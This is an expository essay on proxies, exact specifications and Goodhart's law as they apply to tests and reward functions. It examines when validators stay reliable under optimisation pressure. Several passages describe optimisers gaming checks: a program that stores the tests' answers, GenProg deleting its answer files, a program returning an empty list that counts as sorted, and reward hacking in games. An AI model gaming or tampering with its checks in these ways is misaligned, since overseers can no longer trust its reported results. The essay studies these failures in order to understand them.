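# Exact specifications and proxies: when tests and validators stay reliable under optimisation

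## Goals, proxies and optimisation pressure

Programmers check code with test suites, engineers check parts against interface contracts (written agreements on what one component must supply to another), and mathematicians can check proofs with software. Some of these checks specify exactly what their users want, so anything that passes satisfies the user. Others are proxies, which match what the user wants in ordinary cases but may not in unusual ones. This distinction matters little for an occasional check, but it matters a great deal when a person or an automatic process works hard to pass, because that effort tends to lead to the unusual cases.

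Suppose a programmer wants a function that returns the largest number in a list, and writes five tests for it. One program stores the first number, then goes through the rest, replacing the stored number whenever it finds a larger one. A second program does the same but starts from zero. All five test lists contain only positive numbers, so both programs pass every test. On the list −3, −8, −5, the second program returns zero, which is not in the list. The two programs' test results are identical, even though the second passed only because no test list was entirely negative.

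The programmer's *goal* is a program that returns the largest number in every list, whether or not anyone has written that down. The test suite is the *artifact* and also a *validator*, since running it accepts or rejects a candidate. An *exact specification* would be a criterion that agreed with the goal on every program the search could produce. The five tests are a *proxy*: the programmer relies on them in place of the goal because passing them and meeting the goal usually go together. A program that passes the tests but misses the goal is a *false acceptance*. These labels depend on the goal as much as on the tests. If a shop only needs to compare prices, the program that starts from zero is correct, because prices are never negative.

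Language models write many programs of this sort. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had models write many solutions to each problem in HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks that come with tests. They then ran the solutions that passed these tests on much larger sets of hidden tests. Some failed, and the share that failed was larger for weaker models. The hidden tests are finite too, so the true share of wrong solutions is at least this high. The models dated from 2024 and included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, but *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports the same correlation on extended versions of both collections and on a third, CodeContests.

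Validators can also reject good work. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a coding-agent benchmark whose builders audited their tests and found 28 defects. Of these, 24 caused the tests to reject good work and 2 let bad work pass. The builders had at first blamed the model in all but one case. On one task, the strongest models wrote actual numerical solvers for differential equations, although the tests never required a solver. The scores were therefore good evidence that a program worked against a specified interface, but no evidence that the model that wrote it could solve the equations.

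When retries are possible, accepting a bad program is a much more serious error than rejecting a good one, because a rejection only leads to another attempt, while an acceptance ends the search.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, the usual name for what happens to proxies under pressure, comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to use the money supply to guide policy, hoping to control inflation. Each bank chose the measure of money that had shown the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many relationships between money and income had broken down, most badly for the measures the banks had chosen. The British economist Charles Goodhart commented on this at a conference in Sydney that July, in a paper that the Reserve Bank of Australia lists as containing the first reference to the law. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend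 to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The best-known version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities. She drew on *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996), in which Hoskin had already turned Goodhart's remark into a rule about measures and targets.

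Goodhart said that a relation between two quantities, known only from past data, will *tend* to collapse when an authority puts pressure on one quantity to change the other. Strathern's sentence leaves out the second quantity, the past data and the word "tend". Her concern was also slightly different. Extracts in *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)* show her arguing that the more people expect a given examination result, the less well the examination distinguishes between students. This can happen even when the teaching has gone well, because if everyone learns the material and gets full marks, the examination no longer ranks anybody.

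Goodhart's version of the law applies only to observed regularities, so it does not cover exact specifications. Strathern's version covers any measure and, taken literally, would mean that a proof checker stops being a good measure as soon as mathematicians try to satisfy it.

Even the 1975 version of Goodhart's law is too strong, because some regularities survive pressure. The same article on the law quotes a counterexample from the economist Noah Smith. Populations that washed their hands more had less communicable disease, and the correlation held after governments promoted hand-washing, because washing hands prevents disease. The law alone is not enough to work out which regularities will survive.

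### Four mechanisms

Scott Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed that Goodhart's law covers several different failures. In MIRI's *New paper* (2018), he counts "at least" four mechanisms and credits David Manheim with helping to write them up. The resulting paper, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), starts from a simple model. Every state of the world *s* has a true value G(*s*) to a regulator, who can see only a metric M(*s*) and permits the states where M(*s*) is at least some threshold *c*. Raising *c* makes the selection stricter.

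In the *regressional* case, the metric is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for lucky noise. A programmer who times fifty versions of a program once each and keeps the fastest is partly selecting for versions that ran while the machine was idle. If the goal and the noise follow independent bell curves of equal width centred on zero, a candidate that scores 4 has a true value of 2 on average. Harder selection still improves the goal in this case, but only half as much as it raises the score. Theorems on proxy failure show that other kinds of noise can be much worse. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact metric. It may also have played a part in the 1970s, since a bank that picks the measure with the best record out of several has probably selected partly for luck, and would see that measure do worse afterwards even if nobody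 reacted to the policy.

*Extremal* failure happens when selection pushes into a region where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Someone who predicts storm damage from its readings will do well in ordinary weather but badly in a hurricane. Extending a straight line beyond the narrow range of data it was fitted to causes the same problem.

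Both of those effects need only selection among states that could have come about anyway, whereas *causal* failure needs someone to intervene. If a developer builds a large number of windmills where the measured wind is strongest, they may slow the wind, so that the old measurements no longer apply. A cruder example is a teacher who changes the marks in the grade book, which raises the metric without improving learning. Hand-washing avoids this failure because it acts on the cause of the outcome people want.

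The *adversarial* mechanism involves another agent with its own aims. In the standard story, British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this history "supposed". They also class Campbell's law, the claim that the more a quantitative social indicator counts in decisions, the more people will corrupt it, as adversarial.

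*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the taxonomy's "adversarial" category is too broad to be useful, that Goodhart's original law does not seem to have been about regression, and that three of the categories are statistical while the adversarial one is defined by who is acting. The last objection seems right, since an adversary breaks a proxy through noise, extreme cases or causal interference, as anyone else might. So it helps to ask separately where the gap between metric and goal lies, and how hard and how cleverly something is optimising the metric.

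### Putting a number on pressure

The simplest way to apply pressure is *best-of-n* selection, which draws *n* candidates from a source, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. Here *n* is a rough measure of pressure, but it does not carry over to methods that work differently. Researchers therefore often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the distribution of outputs. To calculate it, they take the logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability after selection to its probability before, then average over the outputs that selection produces. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, and a value of zero means that selection has not changed the distribution.

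For best-of-*n* the calculation is short. Rank every possible candidate by percentile *u*, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An unselected candidate is equally likely to fall anywhere on that scale. The best of *n* falls below *u* only if all *n* do, which has probability *u*ⁿ, so its density at *u* is *n·u*ⁿ⁻¹. The average logarithm of that density is ln *n* plus (*n* − 1) times the average of ln *u*. The average of ln *u* for the best of *n* is −1/*n*, which gives

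divergence = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

For *n* = 4 this is 1.39 − 0.75, about 0.64 nats. For *n* = 1,000 it is 6.91 − 1.00, about 5.9 nats. Taking 250 times as many draws therefore adds a little over five nats, and each further tenfold increase adds only about 2.3. OpenAI estimates that reaching 10 nats takes around 60,000 draws per answer. In its work on summarisation, reinforcement learning (training that adjusts a model towards higher-scoring outputs) could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

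In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, a limitation that matters for tests. The formula is nearly exact when the source rarely produces the same output twice, but can be far off otherwise. For a source with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as the number of draws increases.

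A test suite likewise either passes or fails each candidate. If someone keeps the first candidate that passes, the divergence is the negative natural logarithm of the pass rate, as OpenAI notes for this kind of selection. When one program in a hundred passes, the divergence is 4.6 nats, and having more candidates available does not increase it.

### Blind selection, feedback and adversaries

Best-of-*n* is *blind selection*, meaning that the source of candidates stays the same and takes no account of earlier results. This limits both the benefit and the harm. Suppose 5 per cent of the programs from some source are right, 1 per cent are wrong but pass, and the rest fail. Then one accepted program in six is wrong, however many candidates the programmer is prepared to look at. Stroebl and colleagues argue that because resampling cannot lower the share of false acceptances among the programs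 that pass, that share caps the accuracy resampling can reach, and that in many cases a weak model with an unlimited budget could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

They also penalised mistakes, using 200 samples per HumanEval task. A correct program earned 1 point, and an incorrect program that passed the tests lost between 0 and 8 points, depending on the penalty chosen. With a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even when compute use was not penalised, and it was zero for the weakest models and the highest penalties. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and on hard problems a larger share of the programs that pass are wrong.

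*Search with feedback* removes the ceiling, because each result shapes the next candidate. Programmers who read failure messages search this way, as do evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning. Feedback can lead to a real repair or to a patch such as "if the list is 4, 9, 2, return 9". Where such patches are easier to find than repairs, the share of false acceptances will rise as the search goes on. Stroebl and colleagues warn that a model trained on an imperfect verifier may learn the verifier's weaknesses. The number of nats measures how far the outputs have moved but not in which direction, so it can't show whether a search is finding repairs or such patches. When comparing best-of-*n* with reinforcement learning, OpenAI similarly cautions that "not all nats are equal".

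An *adversary who knows the criterion* hardly needs to search. He reads the five tests and writes a program that stores the five answers. This takes one attempt, so the optimisation pressure is zero if we measure it by counting candidates. But if an ordinary source would produce such a program once in a trillion draws, blind selection would need about a trillion attempts to find one, so the adversary's single attempt is equivalent to about 28 nats of pressure. A contractor whose fee depends on the tests has enough reason to do this, even without ill will.

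An adversary can also use a regulator's selection to advance its own aims. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the regulator's metric is the goal plus some error X. An agent who knows this favours states where a large X occurs together with what the agent wants. When the regulator then selects for high scores, it favours large X and therefore also what the agent wants. This works even if the agent selects only weakly.

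Some criteria seem to stay reliable under all three kinds of pressure. Stroebl and colleagues treat a proof checker as a verifier that never accepts an incorrect proof, a property logicians call soundness. If so, an accepted proof deserves the same trust whether it was the first candidate or the billionth, and whether it came from luck, a long guided search or someone who had studied the checker's code for a way to get a false proof accepted. A test suite is also a program that accepts or rejects candidates, but it offers no such guarantee. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) observes that unit tests treat a program as a black box and are less comprehensive than a proof checker. Why do some criteria stay reliable under this pressure while others do not?

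## What makes a specification exact

A validator stays reliable under optimisation when the optimiser cannot produce a candidate that passes it but misses the goal. Let *A* be the set of candidates the validator accepts, *G* the set that meet the goal, and *D* the *reachable domain*, the set of all candidates the optimiser can produce.

### Sound, complete and exact checks

- A check is *sound* if every reachable candidate that it accepts meets the goal: *A* ∩ *D* ⊆ *G*.
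- A check is *complete* if it accepts every reachable candidate that meets the goal: *G* ∩ *D* ⊆ *A*.
- A check is *exact* if it is both, so that accepted candidates and good candidates are the same within *D*: *A* ∩ *D* = *G* ∩ *D*.

Soundness makes acceptance safe however hard the search, and the proof takes two lines:

1. Whatever the search submits is in *D*, and whatever the check accepts is in *A*.
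2. If the check is sound, everything in both *A* and *D* is also in *G*, so an accepted candidate meets the goal.

This proof does not depend on how many candidates there are or how they were produced, so it covers blind selection, feedback and adversaries. It assumes that *A* stays the same during the search, which is not always true.

The only drawback of an incomplete check is that it rejects some good work. The Rust compiler, for example, checks how a program uses memory before translating it. No method can settle every question about what a program will do, so the compiler rejects some correct programs that it cannot verify. Brown University's edition of the Rust manual describes this as an inconvenience to the programmer but not a catastrophe.

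A sound check can still reject many correct solutions, and one that rejects everything is sound but useless. Stroebl and colleagues accept that a proof checker might in principle reject every correct solution a model could produce, in which case further attempts would never help. They think it is unclear whether this happens in practice.

The same definitions apply to formal specifications of programs. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to turn 581 programming-contest problems into specifications for Verus, a tool that proves Rust programs correct. The paper illustrates the possible errors with the problem of finding the first position of a number in a sorted list, or returning −1 if the number does not occur. One faulty specification is unsound because it accepts any position that holds the number. For the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and the number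 20, it accepts position 3, although the first 20 is at position 1 (counting from 0). Another is incomplete because it does not allow −1, so it rejects the correct answer when the number is missing.

A specification also states which inputs a program has to handle, and mistakes there have the opposite effect. One of the faulty versions requires every number in the list to be larger than the one before. Agarwal and colleagues class it as incomplete because it excludes valid inputs such as 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. But this exclusion also lets wrong programs pass, since a program only has to be right on lists without repeats. For example, a program that looks at the middle of the list first and stops when it finds a match would pass, yet when searching for 20 in the excluded list it returns position 2 instead of 1. A specification that admits unsorted lists, on the other hand, will reject good programs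 that rely on the sorting. To avoid confusion, *A* and *G* should contain the things that someone is choosing between, so if that person is choosing a program, they are sets of programs.

Writing an exact specification is harder than these small examples suggest. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model that Agarwal and colleagues tested, succeeded on 77.8 per cent of the problems. The other frontier models succeeded on 51.1 to 57.8 per cent. Models often failed to specify problems for which they could write correct code. Some of the specifications that passed may also be wrong, because the researchers checked each one against a finite set of cases, including inputs that contestants had devised to break one another's programs. A language model acting as judge missed 26 per cent of the failures that these cases caught.

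The terms "sound" and "complete" vary in meaning. *SpecRL* (2026) compares a specification with an existing program instead of with what the user wants. It defines a specification as sound if it allows everything the program does, and complete if it allows nothing else. By this definition, a specification that allows every possible output is sound, but it would accept any new program it was used to check.

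### Sorting the list 2, 1, 2

Suppose the goal is to sort the list 2, 1, 2, and a test checks only whether the output is in order. The correct output, 1, 2, 2, passes, but so does the empty list, since it contains no two numbers in the wrong order.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by making random changes and keeping the versions that pass more tests. MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a sorting program with a bug, and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg changed the program so that it always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no items out of order.

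A better check would also require the output to have the same length and the same set of values as the input. This excludes the empty list. But it accepts both 1, 1, 2 and 1, 2, 2 for the same input, because each has three entries and contains the values 1 and 2. If the values were payments, a list that passed the check could have one payment wrong.

This second check would already be exact if no input contained a repeated number, because three different values can all fit in three places only if each appears once. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) likewise treats matching membership as enough to identify a rearrangement when the input has no repeats. The length test is still necessary, because 1, 1, 2 has the same members as 1, 2.

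*Loop invariants* (2012), a survey of the conditions programmers use to prove programs correct, gives the usual specification for sorting, which requires the output to be in order and to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. For the input 2, 1, 2, the only correct output is 1, 2, 2.

*Equivalence Checking of Non-deterministic Operations* (2019) proves that the same is true for every list. If two outputs both pass, each is an ordered rearrangement of the input, so both begin with the input's smallest element. Removing that element from both leaves two ordered rearrangements of the same shorter list, which must begin with the same element for the same reason. Repeating this until nothing is left shows that the two outputs are identical.

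The proof relies on the elements having a *total order*, which means that for any two different elements, one must come before the other. *Djinnlang* (2026), a programming language in which a language model writes code to fit a specification, requires the model to prove that the order is total before it accepts that a sorting specification has a single answer. Whole numbers have a total order, but customer records sorted by age do not, because two customers may both be 40. Either record can then come first, and the check accepts both results. This is harmless if the user doesn't care about the order of ties, but the check is unsound if the user wants tied records to stay in their original order.

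A specification can also cover every output of a program, not just one. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* requires the output to be a sorted rearrangement of the input for every list of natural numbers. It uses the proof checker Rocq to prove that three versions of a sorting method meet this requirement, which no finite set of test lists could establish.

Even this requirement does not cover everything people usually want from a sorting program. It only relates inputs to outputs, so it does not limit running time. A program could meet it by trying every arrangement of the list until it found one in order. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 billion billion arrangements, which would take about 77 years to go through at a billion per second. The requirement does not restrict side effects either, so a program that sorts the list correctly and then deletes the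 user's files still satisfies it.

Further conditions can close these gaps, but each one has to be exact too. In another GenProg project, the experimenters wanted programs that finished soon, and as a proxy they limited how much processor time a program could use. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which stayed within the limit because a sleeping program does no computing.

### Why hard tasks make an unsound check less reliable

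When a check is unsound, the damage depends heavily on how often the candidates are any good. The numbers in this calculation are illustrative. Suppose that 0.1 per cent of all the candidates from some source are false acceptances, and that the check accepts every good candidate. If *g* is the percentage of candidates that are truly good, then

bad share of accepted work = 0.1 / (0.1 + *g*).

| Truly good candidates | Bad share of accepted work |
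|---|---|
| 50% | about 0.2% |
| 1% | about 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.01% | about 91% |

In every row, the check wrongly accepts one candidate in a thousand. On the easy task this hardly matters, because good candidates outnumber the false acceptances by 500 to 1. On the hardest task the false acceptances outnumber the good candidates by 10 to 1, so most accepted candidates are bad.

A wrong program can pass its tests without anyone cheating. Stroebl and colleagues read ten of the wrong programs that had passed and found ordinary mistakes. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Other programs failed on an empty list or were too slow for large inputs.

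By the same calculation, extra attempts can greatly raise the share of bad work when a batch mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose half the tasks in a large batch are easy, like the first row of the table, and half are hard, like the last row. With one attempt per task, almost everything that passes comes from the easy half, and only about 0.4 per cent of it is bad. With unlimited attempts, every task eventually yields something that passes, so half of the accepted work comes from the hard tasks, and about 46 per cent of all accepted work is bad.

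This argument's weak point is its assumption that the rate of false acceptances stays at 0.1 per cent. The rate will differ between tasks, and Stroebl and colleagues found that tasks with poor tests accounted for much of the effect they measured. A hard task with very thorough tests could be safer than an easy one with carelessly written tests, but the hard task's tests would have to be much better. If only 0.01 per cent of candidates are good, the check could wrongly accept no more than about one candidate in a million to keep the share of accepted candidates that are bad below 1 per cent.

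Completeness matters more for this check than for a sound one. If the check also rejects half of the good candidates on the hardest task, the share of accepted candidates that are bad rises from 91 to about 95 per cent. With a sound check, that share is zero in every row, however many good candidates the check rejects.

### When the criterion is a score

Many criteria give a score instead of accepting or rejecting. For these, the equivalent of exactness is that the score ranks all the options in *D* in the same order as the goal does. Only the order matters, so doubling every score makes no difference.

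A weaker condition is that every top scorer in *D* is also among the best options by the goal. This is enough for a search that always finds a top scorer, but not for one that may stop earlier. Suppose three plans are worth 3, 2 and 1 to the user but score 3, 1 and 2. A search that finds all three will pick the best plan, but one that finds only the second and third will pick the third, which is the worst.

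*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies another condition, for reward functions, the scores used in reinforcement learning. A pair of reward functions is called *hackable* if there are two ways of behaving that they rank in opposite orders, with no ties. Otherwise the pair is *unhackable*, and raising the proxy reward can never lower the true one.

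Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point but rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom. This proxy is unhackable because the robot can increase its reward only by cleaning more of the rewarded rooms. At worst it leaves the kitchen uncleaned as a result, so the total value to the owner never falls. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy becomes hackable, because the robot then gets more reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more to the owner.

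An unhackable proxy guarantees that a higher reward will not leave the robot's owner worse off, but it does not guarantee the best result. The robot can earn the full reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom while the kitchen stays dirty, so this proxy fails the condition on top scorers.

Even that guarantee depends on what the robot can do. Suppose it can also toss a coin to decide whether to clean a room. If it cleans only the attic, and only on heads, its average reward and the average value to the owner are both 0.5. If it always cleans only the kitchen, its reward is 0 and the value is 1. The same proxy is now hackable, because the coin toss earns more reward than cleaning the kitchen but is worth less to the owner.

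Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for decision problems with finitely many situations and actions. When the agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, an unhackable proxy must either rank all behaviours equally or rank them in the same order as the true reward. The same result holds among only the behaviours that come close to the maximum reward. But if the agent is limited to a finite list of behaviours that are not all the same in effect, there are always unhackable proxies that neither rank all behaviours equally nor match the true reward's order.

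*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this standard "clearly too restrictive" as a definition of a reasonable proxy. Skalse and colleagues partly agree. Their definition counts a proxy as hackable if it gives a bad score to any excellent behaviour, even one the agent would never come across, and they note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. A hackable proxy may therefore work well in practice, particularly under light optimisation pressure, but a guarantee that holds for every search requires the strict condition.

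### Closed domains

In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Training an agent to maximise the score makes it good at the game, even far beyond human skill. The score does not perfectly match what people want. Bricks at the back are worth more points, so a high-scoring agent tends to hit them first, even when a person would prefer to finish the round sooner. But no sequence of paddle movements combines a very high score with bad play.

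More training does not change this, because it only makes the agent better at choosing among the same movements. Nobody would want the agent to rearrange the world to raise its Breakout score, but it cannot do so. Its reachable domain is *closed*, meaning that the rules of the game fix its options in advance.

A closed domain is not enough to make a specification exact. Skalse and colleagues mention a boat-racing game in which the boat learned to spin in circles and collect bonus items instead of following the track. This behaviour was possible within the game from the start, and it earned a higher score.

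Bugs can also make a domain larger than its designers believed. A team at the University of Freiburg trained an agent on Q\*bert, another Atari game, in which the player completes a level by hopping across platforms. Lehman and colleagues report that the agent found a sequence of moves that finished the first level without starting the second. The platforms blinked, and the agent collected points while it wandered about, raising the best known score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. Even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the bug. The agent used only the ordinary controls, but it reached states that nobody had considered when they took the score as a measure of skill.

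In a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One student's program evolved to play a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include that move, ran out of memory, crashed and lost the match. Winning was a fair measure of good play only among programs that did not crash one another.

A more serious problem arises when a candidate can interfere with the check itself. In one of the GenProg experiments, the scoring program compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted those files. The rule that outputs must match the answers had not changed, but with no answers to compare, the scoring program gave perfect scores to that candidate and to others that were still broken. The two-line proof then fails at its first step, because *A* is no longer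 the set that somebody showed to be sound.

Adding options to *D* can create false acceptances, but removing options cannot, so a check that is sound on *D* is also sound on every subset of *D*. Similarly, a score that ranks all the options in *D* correctly also ranks those in any subset correctly. The weaker condition on top scorers can fail when options are removed. For example, if the best of the three plans became unavailable, the top scorer would be the worst plan.

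An experimenter can therefore repair an unsound check by tightening it or by taking options away from the optimiser. Lehman and colleagues report that one of these eventually worked in each GenProg case. Requiring the output to be a rearrangement of the input would have ruled out the empty list, while preventing the file deletions required a limit on what candidates could access. Such a limit has to hold against whatever optimiser is in use. If someone later uses the same check with a stronger search, or gives the candidates network access, the earlier proof of soundness covers only the old options, and the new ones need their own proof.

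## When optimising a proxy harms the goal

Few criteria are exact, but people regularly maximise inexact ones, often with good results. Whether this harms the goal depends largely on what must be given up to raise the score, and on how much of that there was at the start.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this trade-off. In the model, a state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature a person cares about. More of any feature is better, and each has a lower bound. A limit representing finite resources rules out high values for every feature at once. The person gives a robot a proxy that rewards some of the features but omits at least one. The robot then changes the world gradually, staying within the limit, to make the proxy as high as possible.

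If this process settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends at its lower bound. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that an omitted feature is above its lower bound in the final state.
2. Lowering it slightly does not affect the proxy, and it frees some resources.
3. Spending those resources on a feature that the proxy includes raises the proxy.
4. The final state therefore did not have the highest possible proxy score, which contradicts the assumption that the robot had finished.

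The proof requires the cost and the proxy to vary continuously and to increase with each feature they depend on. The theorem holds however important the omitted feature is. But the theorem alone does not show that the person is worse off overall, since the gains elsewhere may be worth more than what the robot gave up.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives an example with two features, *x* and *y*, which could be happiness and beauty. True value is *x* + *y*. Resources are limited so that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither feature can fall below zero. The best state divides the resources equally, so that 2ˣ = 10 and both features are about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Suppose *y* is hard to measure, so the proxy is *x* alone. Maximising *x* drives *y* to zero, which leaves 2ˣ = 19, so *x* and true value are both about 4.25.

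Optimising the proxy lowers true value from 6 to 4.25 for someone who starts at (3, 3), but raises it from 4 to 4.25 for someone who starts at (2, 2). The proxy, the limit and the final state are the same in both cases.

The model makes no assumption about the route. One possible route from (3, 3) raises *x* alone until the resources run out, then starts to give up *y*:

| *x* | *y* | True value |
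|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Gaining the last quarter of a unit of *x* means giving up two units of *y*, because each further unit of *x* takes twice the resources of the one before. A person who follows the same kind of route from (2, 2) reaches a total of 6 at (4, 2), but the total then drops to 4.25. They end slightly better off than at the start, but would have done much better to stop at (4, 2).

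Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell trace the decline to trades that are worthwhile at first but become harmful later, either because each further increase in a feature adds less value or because it requires giving up more of the others. Their example is a service that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the amounts of the four features can add up to at most 100, so the highest possible true value is 20, with each feature at 5. If the designers reward only revenue and engagement, and the other two fall to zero, true value cannot exceed about 14.1. The simulated service began with high diversity and well-being. Its true value rose, levelled off and then fell below its starting level, whichever two features the designers rewarded.

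### Conditions for harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for a condition that would guarantee a loss. The condition, which Neth calls Compactness, concerns all the states that satisfy the cost limit and are worth at least some amount *u*, whether or not they satisfy the lower bounds. For every *u*, this set must include its own boundary and not stretch to infinity. Roughly, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction will either run out of resources or make things worse than *u*.

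They prove that Compactness is equivalent to a guarantee about every proxy that omits a feature. For any level of value, however low, and any omitted feature, maximising the proxy will eventually bring true value down to that level or below it if the feature's lower bound is low enough.

Compactness holds in Neth's example. If *y* could fall to −1, even the person who started at (2, 2) would end up worse off, because *x* would reach only 4.29 and the total would drop from 4 to 3.29. If *y* could fall to −10, the total would be about −5.7.

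Neth objects that this condition is too weak in one way, because it guarantees harm only if the omitted feature can fall far enough. In the original example, that feature cannot fall far enough, so the person who starts at (2, 2) gains even though Compactness holds.

In another way, he argues, Compactness is too strong, because it excludes every measure of value that has a floor, and a condition for harm should not depend on whether value has one. If the floor is zero, every feasible state is worth at least zero, and without the lower bounds the feasible states stretch to infinity. Neth replaces *x* + *y* with 1/(1 + e^−(*x* + *y*)), which ranks all states in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. Maximising *x* from (3, 3) still makes things worse, but Compactness no longer holds.

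He proposes two conditions instead:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state with the highest true value, at least one omitted feature is above its lower bound.
- *Actual Balance*: some omitted feature is above its lower bound today, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its lower bound is worth less than today's state.

Maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lower bound. If Minimal Balance holds, the result will therefore be worse than the best possible state. If Actual Balance holds, the result will also be worse than doing nothing. In the example, Minimal Balance always holds because *y* is 3.32 in the best state. Actual Balance holds at any starting point where *y* is above zero and the total is more than 4.25, so it holds at (3, 3) but not at (2, 2).

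Neth also measures the loss from maximising *x*. Compared with the best state, the loss is about 2.4, so it would be worth giving up as much as that to find and maximise the true value instead. Compared with the starting point, maximising *x* loses 1.75 if the start is (3, 3) and gains 0.25 if it is (2, 2).

Accepting Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, since the condition directly compares today's state with the kind of state the search will reach. But people can often judge whether it holds without predicting the search in detail. Neth imagines a university department that counts publications and ignores their significance. Its members can ask whether they prefer their present research to any number of papers with the least possible significance. If they do, maximising the count will eventually do harm, although the theorem doesn't show how soon.

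*Constructing Goodhart*, a forum post, gives a reason why many searches start where harm is likely. Its example is an old story about Soviet nail factories, which officials judged by the number of nails they made. Using this number to decide how many machines to run is harmless, because in the post's simplified factory the machines affect economic value only through the number of nails. Using it to choose the mould can do harm, because a smaller mould produces more nails but also smaller ones. However, a mould chosen at random might well make giant, useless nails, and shrinking it would then improve both number and size.

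Real factories rarely start from a random mould. People usually agree to changes that improve one thing and worsen nothing else, so the easy improvements have already happened. Economists call the resulting state *Pareto optimal*, meaning that nothing can improve unless something else gets worse. From there, making more nails must reduce their size or strength. True value may still rise for a while, for instance if the factory had been making too few nails of needlessly high quality.

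If trade-offs cause the harm, one remedy is to prevent them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot keeps every feature the proxy omits at its present level, a suitable proxy rises only when true value does. From (3, 3), the robot would raise *x* to 3.58 and stop with a total of 6.58, close to the best possible 6.64. The proxy becomes reliable because the robot can reach fewer states. This is difficult to arrange because the robot must protect features that nobody has listed for it.

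Another remedy is to change the proxy as the world changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under Compactness and some further assumptions, a person can reach the best state this way. The person repeatedly chooses a proxy made of the features that currently matter most and least, and the robot holds the rest fixed. Neth replies that someone who could measure every feature, and how much it matters, would have little need for a proxy.

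### Errors with long tails

A proxy may also cover the whole goal but measure it with some error. *Constructing Goodhart* quotes a reply by John Maxwell, who argued that if the errors are unrelated to the goal and roughly constant in size, "you're still best off maximizing the heck out of that proxy". He reasoned that the highest-scoring candidates tend to have both a large error and a high true value.

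El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether optimising a proxy harms the goal depends on the *tail* of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rarer as they get larger. In most of their cases, the proxy is the goal plus an independent error. They raise the passing score and examine what happens to the candidates that still pass.

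To see why the tail matters, suppose that candidates' true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, averaging 0.5, and that errors are always positive, averaging one sixth. Once the passing score is above 1, every candidate needs some error to pass, and better candidates need less.

If the errors follow an exponential distribution, each extra 0.1 of error that a candidate needs in order to pass divides its chance of passing by 1.8. A candidate worth 0.9 is therefore 1.8 times as likely to pass as one worth 0.8, whatever the passing score. The average true value of the candidates that pass stays at about 0.84 as the passing score rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a *weak* Goodhart's law, because extra optimisation is useless but harmless.

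The result changes if the errors follow a power law, in which very large errors are much more common. Suppose the chance of an error larger than *e* is (0.1/*e*)^2.5 when *e* is at least 0.1. The average error is still one sixth. At a passing score of 1.1, the candidate worth 0.9 is 2.8 times as likely to pass as the one worth 0.8. At a passing score of 5, they need errors of at least 4.1 and 4.2, so the better one is only 6 per cent more likely to pass.

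| Passing score | Share of candidates that pass | Their average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 6.5% | 0.88 |
| 1.5 | 0.48% | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.14% | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.0075% | 0.55 |

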